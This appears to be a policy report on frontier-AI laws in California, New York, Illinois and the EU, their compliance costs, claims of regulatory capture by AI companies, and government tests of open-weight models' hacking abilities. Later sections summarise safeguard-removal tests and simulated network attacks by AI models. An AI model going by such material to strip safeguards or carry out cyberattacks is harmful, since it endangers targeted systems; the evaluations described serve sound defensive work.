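Suppose someone downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it for a week on eight H100s. That adds about 2 × 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the original. The result is still a frontier model, because the laws count the original training run too. But the person who fine-tuned it is not a frontier developer in California or New York, where the term covers only people who have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves.

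Illinois's wording is looser. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the computing power used in the original training run. Someone could argue that this makes anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model a frontier developer. That reading would matter most to a bank or an airline with more than $500 million in revenue, which might need a safety framework and a yearly audit merely for adapting an open model. A court would probably reject such a broad reading, but a short clarification from the state would save companies from having to seek legal advice about it.

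The original developer must report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but none of the state laws explains whether these include copies modified by others. New York's governor seemed to think they do. In her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces in part, she wrote that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The reporting section of the amended Act does not repeat this, although another section preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

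Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, that threshold is nearly 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and even above it, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

As a result, someone who cheaply strips the safeguards from an open model generally has no duties under any of these laws' rules on models. Ordinary criminal and civil law still applies if the modified model causes harm, and the original developer may have to report an incident. This arrangement protects hobbyists, but it also means governments collect very little information about modified models under these laws.

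### Four developers under the same laws

The table applies the laws to four hypothetical developers. The start-up trains its own model, charges nothing for it and uses a licence that qualifies for the European exemption. Both laboratories train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Developer | California, New York and Illinois | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who fine-tunes a downloaded model with 2 × 10²¹ operations | No duties | No duties |
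| 12-person start-up that publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations | No duties | Copyright policy and summary of training data |
| Open-weight laboratory with $600 million in revenue | All duties, including the Illinois audit | All duties, with no open-source exemption |
| Closed laboratory with $50 billion in revenue | All duties, including the Illinois audit | All duties |

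The volunteer could still take on duties by turning the model into a product for a high-risk use in Europe, such as ranking job applicants. Posting the weights alone would not create those duties.

The start-up has spent around $4 million on computing. If it trained its next model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, for about $28 million, it would still have no duties in the United States. In the EU, it would lose the open-source exemption and have to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft until release. The same 12 people would have to do this work or pay someone else to. Of all the thresholds in these laws, the European one is therefore probably the harshest for an ambitious small developer to cross.

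The two laboratories have the same legal duties. If compliance cost each of them $3 million a year, an illustrative figure, that would be 0.5 per cent of the open laboratory's revenue and 0.006 per cent of the closed one's. The open laboratory would probably also pay more to get started. California's legislators observed that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly requires them to continue what they already do, while a newcomer has to write a framework from scratch.

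Even so, $3 million is about 1 per cent of the cost of a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it would hardly drive the open laboratory out of the market. A newcomer that charged less for its models might stay below $500 million in revenue for longer and avoid most of the compliance cost.

Fines also affect the two laboratories differently. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation is 0.5 per cent of the open laboratory's revenue but trivial for the closed one. The EU's fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $18 million for the open laboratory and $1.5 billion for the closed one. Fines that rise with revenue deter firms of different sizes more evenly than a low fixed maximum, which gives the largest firms the least reason to obey.

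Safety frameworks are particularly difficult for developers that release their models openly. Large developers can be fined for breaking the promises in their frameworks, and an open developer cannot promise to monitor users or block dangerous requests once the weights are downloaded. It has to rely on measures taken before release, such as filtering the training data or withholding the model. Incident-reporting deadlines are less of a problem. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline starts running when the developer has enough facts to believe that an incident occurred, so a developer doesn't break the law by being unable to see how others use its model.

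### What compliance costs

No published study appears to have measured what SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models cost developers. California's SB 53 is less than a year old, and RAISE and SB 315 have not taken effect. The available estimates are mostly forecasts, and most concern a different part of the EU AI Act.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that bringing a high-risk system worth about €170,000 into compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission based these figures on a study it had paid for, by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study estimated that creating a quality-management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. A start-up would usually have to bear most of that expense, which a company that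 already has such a system for its medical devices could avoid.

Also in 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that receives money from technology companies, forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS objected that the centre had misused their study, whose figures applied only to high-risk systems, a small minority of AI. The two forecasts used much of the same data and differed mainly in how many systems and companies they assumed would bear the full cost.

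Start-ups expected the high-risk rules to cover more systems than the Commission did. The appliedAI Initiative, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI and has large companies as partners, surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022. A third thought their systems would count as high-risk, compared with the Commission's assumption of 5 to 15 per cent. Half expected the Act to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16 per cent were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development. The survey measured expectations, and start-ups that disliked the proposal may have been more likely to respond. Still, it suggests that unclear categories can worry many firms that the final rules would barely affect.

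Trade associations have also raised such concerns. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that the association's members found the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies, and that the Omnibus addressed several of their complaints. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding, so its views are not simply those of small firms. The costs of the high-risk rules remain mostly unmeasured because the rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

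The closest official estimate for frontier models came from the US Commerce Department, which in 2024 proposed quarterly reports from companies planning training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It expected at most 15 companies to qualify and forecast a total burden of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company. At $150 an hour, that would be about $50,000 per company. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, so nobody could check the forecast against actual reporting. Agencies seeking new powers also have a reason to understate the paperwork. But even if the department's estimate were 100 times too low, reporting would cost each company about $5 million a year.

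Reporting is also only part of the work of compliance. A model evaluation needs specialists and computing, an auditor charges fees, and a regulator may ask follow-up questions. The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler warns in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers could settle much of the uncertainty about costs by publishing the staff hours and outside fees they spend on each duty, and Illinois will have a good opportunity to collect these figures once audits begin.

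### Designs that spare small developers

Exemptions are the simplest way to protect small developers, and the state laws rely on them heavily. They remove the burden completely for nearly everyone. But a capable developer with little money may escape scrutiny, and a growing firm's costs jump when it crosses the threshold. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities. This protects researchers who have no compliance staff, though they could in principle train a model as dangerous as a company's.

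Gradual tiers can reduce the jump in costs when a developer first qualifies as large. Illinois gives the developer 90 days before the audit duty begins, but then imposes the whole duty at once. A state could instead cap a developer's audit costs at 1 per cent of its revenue above $500 million. For a $1 million audit, a developer with revenue of $520 million would pay $200,000, and one with $600 million would pay the full price. The largest developers could cover the difference through the fees they already owe the state.

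The way states divide those fees also affects competition. New York and Illinois will charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of running the laws, but neither law specifies whether the shares are equal or proportional to revenue. If running a law cost $6 million and six developers shared it equally, the laboratory with $600 million in revenue would pay $1 million. If the six had combined revenue of $150 billion and paid in proportion to revenue, that laboratory would pay $24,000. Proportional shares would be the easiest improvement, since they need no new programme and cost the state nothing.

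Standard forms reduce the need for lawyers. The states already accept a model card as a transparency report, and the EU has published a template for the summary of training data. A developer covered by all three state laws could still have to report the same incident to three governments. The laws allow each state to accept equivalent federal reporting, but Congress has not created a general reporting duty that would qualify. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If forms are too rigid, however, developers will fill in the boxes and leave out whatever is new about their model.

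Publicly funded testing would reduce developers' costs further, because it moves a fixed cost to the taxpayer. A government laboratory could build a biological or cyber test once and run it on many models, which should cost less than having every developer build its own. This would help small developers only if the laboratory had enough staff to test their models promptly and its results counted towards legal compliance.

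Shared computing addresses a larger expense than compliance. SB 53 creates a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud for research, but only if the legislature funds it. The consortium is to deliver its plan by January 2027 and then dissolve. In Illinois, SB 315 became law without a public cluster. A separate bill, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, proposed one similar to CalCompute, called ILCompute, and went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026. A public cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, but would need almost eight years for 10²⁶. It would therefore be very useful to academics and people adapting open models, but would hardly help a new competitor at the frontier.

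Frontier laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust suits when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and the distillation of their models by Chinese companies. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed that laboratories claiming this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Competing cloud companies could then host the models, which would push prices towards the cost of computing.

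The proposal would appeal to small firms because it would give them strong American models to build on without new duties. A predictable schedule would help them plan, and the companies paying for the evaluations could easily afford them. The proposal also does not compel anyone to publish a model, since a laboratory could decline the safe harbour.

But the safe harbour would let the largest companies cooperate against distillation, which is one of the cheapest ways for a small rival to catch up. Congress would have to limit the protection to sharing information about real attacks and exclude agreements on prices, customers or ordinary licence terms. The laboratories might also release models just good enough to satisfy the bargain while undercutting small developers that sell services based on their own open models. Whoever ran the risk evaluations would decide which weights were released,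 under pressure from a release schedule. Letting evaluators postpone a release without ending the laboratory's antitrust protection would reduce that pressure, provided the laboratory could not use repeated postponements to avoid releasing anything.

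## What AI companies have asked governments for

Laboratories that ask for protection from antitrust suits are openly asking for a benefit. Critics more often accuse large AI companies of seeking one less openly, by asking for strict safety rules because smaller rivals will be unable to follow them. This accusation applies Stigler's theory of capture to AI. Its predictions can be compared with the companies' long record of testimony, letters and donations.

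### What the capture charge predicts

Incumbents that want rules to block rivals would probably support duties their rivals cannot meet, such as an expensive licence for every capable model or a ban on downloadable weights. They would probably oppose exemptions for small or open developers, and duties that apply only to incumbents, such as an audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Incumbents with other motives would take different positions.

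| Main motive | Duties that small or open rivals cannot meet | Duties that bind only the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking rivals | Support | Oppose |
| Saving its own time and money | Oppose, if the duties also bind the company | Oppose |
| Preventing accidents and misuse | Support, if the danger seems great enough | Support |
| Selling chips, computing or software to users of open models | Oppose | Little interest |

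Companies have mixed motives, and their most threatening rivals may be other large companies. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewed a former congressional staffer who thought that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law would spare them new spending while their competitors had to catch up. A company might therefore support a duty on large developers because it would burden a large rival, and its support would look like concern for safety.

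### OpenAI and the licence

The critics' best example is from May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee to consider licensing advanced models. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records him agreeing that a new agency should be able to take a licence away. Altman said the easiest way to decide which models need a licence would be by the amount of computing used to train them, but he preferred to decide by what they could do, such as influence people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He said he didn't want to stop start-ups, individual researchers or the open-source community, who could work under a different framework.

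With those exemptions, the licence requirement would not have applied to most of the developers whom critics of early regulation worry about. It would still have applied to a new company trying to reach the frontier, and perhaps to open models as they improved. A threshold based on a model's ability to persuade could have covered quite modest models, depending on how officials measured it. Later in the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration in the industry. Altman replied that few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this had benefits as well as dangers because there would be fewer to watch. This view suited OpenAI, which expected to be one of those companies.

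IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, resisted the idea of a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate high-risk uses of AI. IBM sells AI to businesses, so the rules it preferred would have applied to its own customers.

Public testimony also includes only part of what a company asks for. A month after the hearing, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to lighten parts of the AI Act. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

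Two years later, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave joined him in urging a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

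Regulatory capture does not explain this reversal well. OpenAI faced stronger competition in 2025 than in 2023, including from DeepSeek's open-weight R1, so it had more reason to want a barrier to competitors. But an American licence would have delayed OpenAI's own releases without binding a Chinese developer. OpenAI probably changed its position to save time and to suit a new government that disliked regulation. The reversal also suggests that the 2023 proposal was never a firm commitment, whatever the motive behind it.

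### Two California bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, shows how companies reacted to a strict rule with a high threshold. It would have applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing to train a frontier model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one. They would have had to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut their models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

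OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. So did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and many open-source developers, who feared that the original developer would be responsible for copies that other people had modified. Large companies trying to capture regulation would oppose a duty that binds only the richest firms, but so would companies that simply disliked the expense. The large companies' opposition does count against the popular version of the capture charge, in which large laboratories welcome any strict rule because small ones will suffer more.

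Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop the proposed new regulator and to let the state sue only after a disaster or when one was imminent. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a newer competitor of OpenAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. That limit protected small developers, but Newsom argued that the bill might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

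SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, cost developers much less to comply with. It kept the requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents, but dropped the shutdown and audit requirements. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers that followed European or federal arrangements as complying with California's rules. Trade associations such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while Meta called it a positive step after it became law.

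The large laboratories' opposition softened as the duties became lighter, which suggests that cost mattered to them. Anthropic's endorsement is harder to interpret. The company published its own safety framework in 2023, so it was in the position the former congressional staffer described, but a company that believed in safety frameworks would also have adopted one early and wanted others to do the same.

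### Spending on lobbying and elections

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported to Congress that they spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million. Meta's figure also covers subjects such as privacy and children's safety online, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

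Election spending is larger and easier to interpret, because the committees state their aims. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light federal rules over state ones, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group co-led by Brad Carson that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

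Most of this money went to candidates running against those who promised strict rules, which suggests that large companies don't mainly want such rules as a barrier to competitors. But light rules can serve the donors' interests too, and a single federal standard would save money for every company that sells across the country. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in many young AI companies, so some of its political spending benefits small firms.

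### Pressure on the White House order

In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order that would have asked developers to let the government examine frontier models for up to 90 days before release. The draft made participation voluntary and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington.

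Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the order, and that the opposition came from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Sacks reportedly feared that the review would work like a licence and that a later government could easily make it compulsory. All three spoke with Trump in the day before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Others in the industry had narrower concerns, such as why the Treasury would lead the work on security flaws and whether companies could still share a model with allied governments during the review.

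Trump said that he disliked parts of the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Some of the sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend. On 2 June he signed a version that reduced the early access to at most 30 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

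The order became weaker after the executives reportedly objected, but it is hard to say how much they influenced the change. Most accounts of the phone calls rely on anonymous sources, and government departments were also arguing over who should lead the testing.

The companies' positions were nearly the reverse of what one would expect if the capture charge were true. The order was meant for models with exceptional hacking abilities. In May, those were Anthropic's Mythos and probably OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which tests had found almost as capable. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the review, though it would have affected them first. The reported opponents led companies that it would probably have affected later.

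The White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to Kahn, and had not examined OpenAI's plans as closely. Anthropic stood to gain from a written procedure, which might have led the White House to treat the two companies more equally. Both companies might also have hoped that a voluntary review would reduce the demand for a compulsory one. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just asked him to require tests and approval before release.

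The opponents' worry about delay was reasonable. The best closed model is currently about ninety days ahead of the best downloadable one, so a laboratory that waited the full ninety days could lose most of its lead before selling anything. Reviews could also form a queue. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six frontier models in three months.

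Even a voluntary review can favour large firms by giving them early access to a model, an advantage that has little to do with compliance costs. Under the draft, officials would have helped to choose the "trusted partners" who could use a model before the public. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but warned that this would let officials pick winners. A large bank or software company with early access could find and repair its own security flaws, while a small competitor outside the group would have to wait. None of the reported objections concerned this problem.

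### Who signed the open-weights letter

The open letter against premature restrictions on open weights had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and IBM, when Microsoft published it on 24 July. OpenAI and Google initially abstained but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August.

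The signatories sell very different things. The last column of the table is an inference from each group's business and does not describe what every member has requested.

| Group | Examples among the signatories | What they sell | Rules they may gain from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Processors for training and running models | Free release of weights, public spending on computing, few limits on exports |
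| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI | Computing time, often with open models ready to run | Freedom to host any open model |
| Open developers | Mistral, Arcee AI | Services based on models they publish | Exemptions for open models, legal distillation |
| Application companies | Replit, Perplexity | Products built on models | Rules that keep models cheap and make it easy to switch supplier |
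| Closed laboratories | OpenAI, Google | Access to models on machines they control | Limits on open rivals and on distillation, light rules for their own releases |

Nvidia has a fairly clear interest in open models, which can increase its chip sales by spreading the use of AI (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). The letter also asks the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and chip makers and cloud companies would probably receive much of any money spent on this. Cloud companies earn money from open models regardless of who made them, including models from Chinese laboratories they have never paid.

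OpenAI and Google, two of the largest closed laboratories, signed a letter opposing restrictions on open weights. The capture charge implies that they would favour such restrictions, since free models compete with what they sell. The letter even defends distillation as a legitimate technique, which Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found surprising. But their late signatures are weak evidence of what the two companies ask for in private. The letter commits its signatories to nothing and leaves room for action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Both companies also publish some open-weight models, and they had just watched Anthropic attract criticism for not signing.

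The number of signatures is also a poor measure of independent support. Andreessen Horowitz signed along with Mistral, Replit and Black Forest Labs, all of which it has invested in. Many other signatories are one another's customers or suppliers. But some companies signed despite ties that might have discouraged them. Amazon, for example, is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

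A company may not have a single view. Four days after the letter appeared, employees of the frontier laboratories published a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Willison reports that by early August it had 1,324 signatures, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By then, OpenAI had signed the letter against premature restrictions. The two documents are compatible, but they would be hard to attribute to one corporate strategy.

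Anthropic's abstention led Sacks and others to accuse it of using safety to protect its business. Some of what it wants would help it commercially. Action against large-scale distillation would slow cheaper competitors, and limits on chip exports would slow Chinese ones while costing Nvidia sales. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the company has also proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release. None of the other large laboratories was by then publicly requesting anything as close to the licence Altman proposed in 2023.

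Yet Anthropic rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, the measure that would have protected it most directly. Mandatory screening would also apply to its own models. During the summer, a dispute with the White House over a security flaw led to export controls that took its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

Knowing Anthropic's motive would not settle whether mandatory testing is a good idea. Even if Sacks is right about the company, a good test could still give warning of a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. A slow or badly designed test could bankrupt a small laboratory waiting for its result, even if Amodei cares only about safety. Nvidia's interest in selling chips likewise has no bearing on whether open weights help defenders. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its review of Anthropic's proposals, considered the company's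 cybersecurity concerns credible but also thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies.

### Capture through weaker rules

The record so far contains more requests for light rules than for strict ones, as specialists expected. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about what companies wanted from AI policy and how they tried to get it. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks in the United States and Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

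Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI products were not yet commercially successful, so their developers had no market to defend. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason is less convincing now, since investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. The second applies to companies training frontier models but not to the much larger number of people who adapt models cheaply.

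The experts most often described companies influencing officials through agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews. It includes telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, and promoting voluntary safety plans that later become the model for laws. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence through academia in ten. In nine, the experts said that companies were withholding information about their models or how they built them. Such withholding matters most to a government trying to learn about risks before it writes rules.

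Open developers can also obtain favourable rules. Two of the experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted it. Another described attempts to broaden the Act's open-source exemption and raise its compute threshold. Mistral was tiny compared with Google, but with a former minister on its side it had more political influence than newcomers are usually assumed to have. The exemption may still have been good policy.

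Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so successful lobbying alone doesn't qualify. Most of the experts they interviewed did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before any of the laws on frontier models had passed. The study is better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how often they succeed.

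*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kinds of influence in news reports. It searched 100 articles for 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing laws, and found 249 instances. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The most frequent argument used to justify the mechanisms was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

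These counts are rough. Two people read each of the 100 articles. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The counts also varied with the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers had collected themselves but in only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say their results cannot show whether any mechanism changed a law.

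The list of 27 mechanisms is better suited to finding pressure for weak rules than for strict ones. None of the mechanisms is a company asking for strict rules to exclude its rivals, so the study could easily have missed the kind of capture that Howard feared. An argument labelled as capture can also still be true. GDPR probably did prevent some useful apps from being built, and a large company that says regulation stifles innovation may be right about a particular rule even if it profits from not having that rule.

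Groups outside the AI industry also have an interest in the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies whose work AI threatens. Those groups might well want strict rules, and open models would be an obvious target because anyone can adapt them to do the same work cheaply.

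All of these groups have more influence when officials cannot judge their claims. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to experts, and many AI experts work for the dominant companies. An official who can measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities can rely less on the company that made it, or on a competitor that wants it restricted.

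## Tests of what open models add to attack and defence

To judge companies' claims about open models, officials need to know how much a release adds to what attackers can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea of marginal risk into a method for evaluators. It has six steps, listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024):

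1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Measure what releasing the weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups attempt the same attack each year, and 20 succeed with existing tools. A new open model would raise that to 50, but a software update would stop 10 of the extra 30. The model's marginal risk is then 20 additional successful attacks a year. A laboratory test showing that the model can carry out the attack would not measure this risk, which also depends on what tools the groups already had and who installs the update.

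In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say what open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. Earlier studies had disagreed partly because they covered different steps of risk assessment and made different assumptions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. It adds that a comparison made on release day can go out of date as people adapt the model, and proposes agreeing in advance on what would trigger a new one.

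How much a new open model adds to attack or defence also depends on what it is compared with. The best closed models are stronger than any open one, but their developers block many dangerous requests and can ban users. Without the new open model, a criminal may therefore use the previous open one. Most government tests compare open models with closed ones, which shows how far open models have come but not what each release adds.

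### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag is the time between a closed frontier model's release and the release of an open model that matches it.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on a set of simulated networks. A data analyst could do some of the tasks, while others require more than ten years' experience in security. One of the simulated networks is a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the company network, it got about as far as a model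 from nearly seven months earlier.

AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

The open models were also cheaper, which a comparison of average scores doesn't show. One attempt on a network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

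*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American testing body CAISI, gives a similar lag. GLM-5.2's cyber capability was close to that of a closed model from four months earlier, and its overall capability was close to that of one from six months earlier. CAISI measured capability by combining many tests into one scale with item response theory, a statistical method based on which models solve which tasks. A 400-point lead on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91 per cent.

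A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In one CAISI test, models try to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced two months earlier, scored 57 per cent.

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models. In November 2025, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged the model to be about eight months behind the American frontier overall, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

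The two governments then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, a few days before the company was due to publish its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, which is closer to what the marginal-risk method requires. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the Chrome test, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. On the 32-step network it reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in the Chrome test, whereas the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

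By December, Moonshot had a stronger model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new networks with better security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the easiest network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to show which model is better, but the open model clearly performed at a similar level. Each successful attack cost about $42.

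Barry made a separate estimate for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table compares the results.

| Source | Open model | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's April test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
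| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Harder simulated networks | About 4 to release, 5 to published weights |

The figures vary with the tasks and models, so a range describes the lag better than a single number. No one was defending these networks, and AISI says that success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

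### What developers test and change before release

Users may remove an open model's safeguards, so a useful test before release has to estimate what the model could do without them. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) made the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The modified model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. The modified model was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier.

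This test is one of the better examples of the marginal-risk method because OpenAI compared the model with both closed and open alternatives. But OpenAI designed the test itself and wanted to release the model, and people who adapt the model later may have better techniques than OpenAI had in 2025.

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent.

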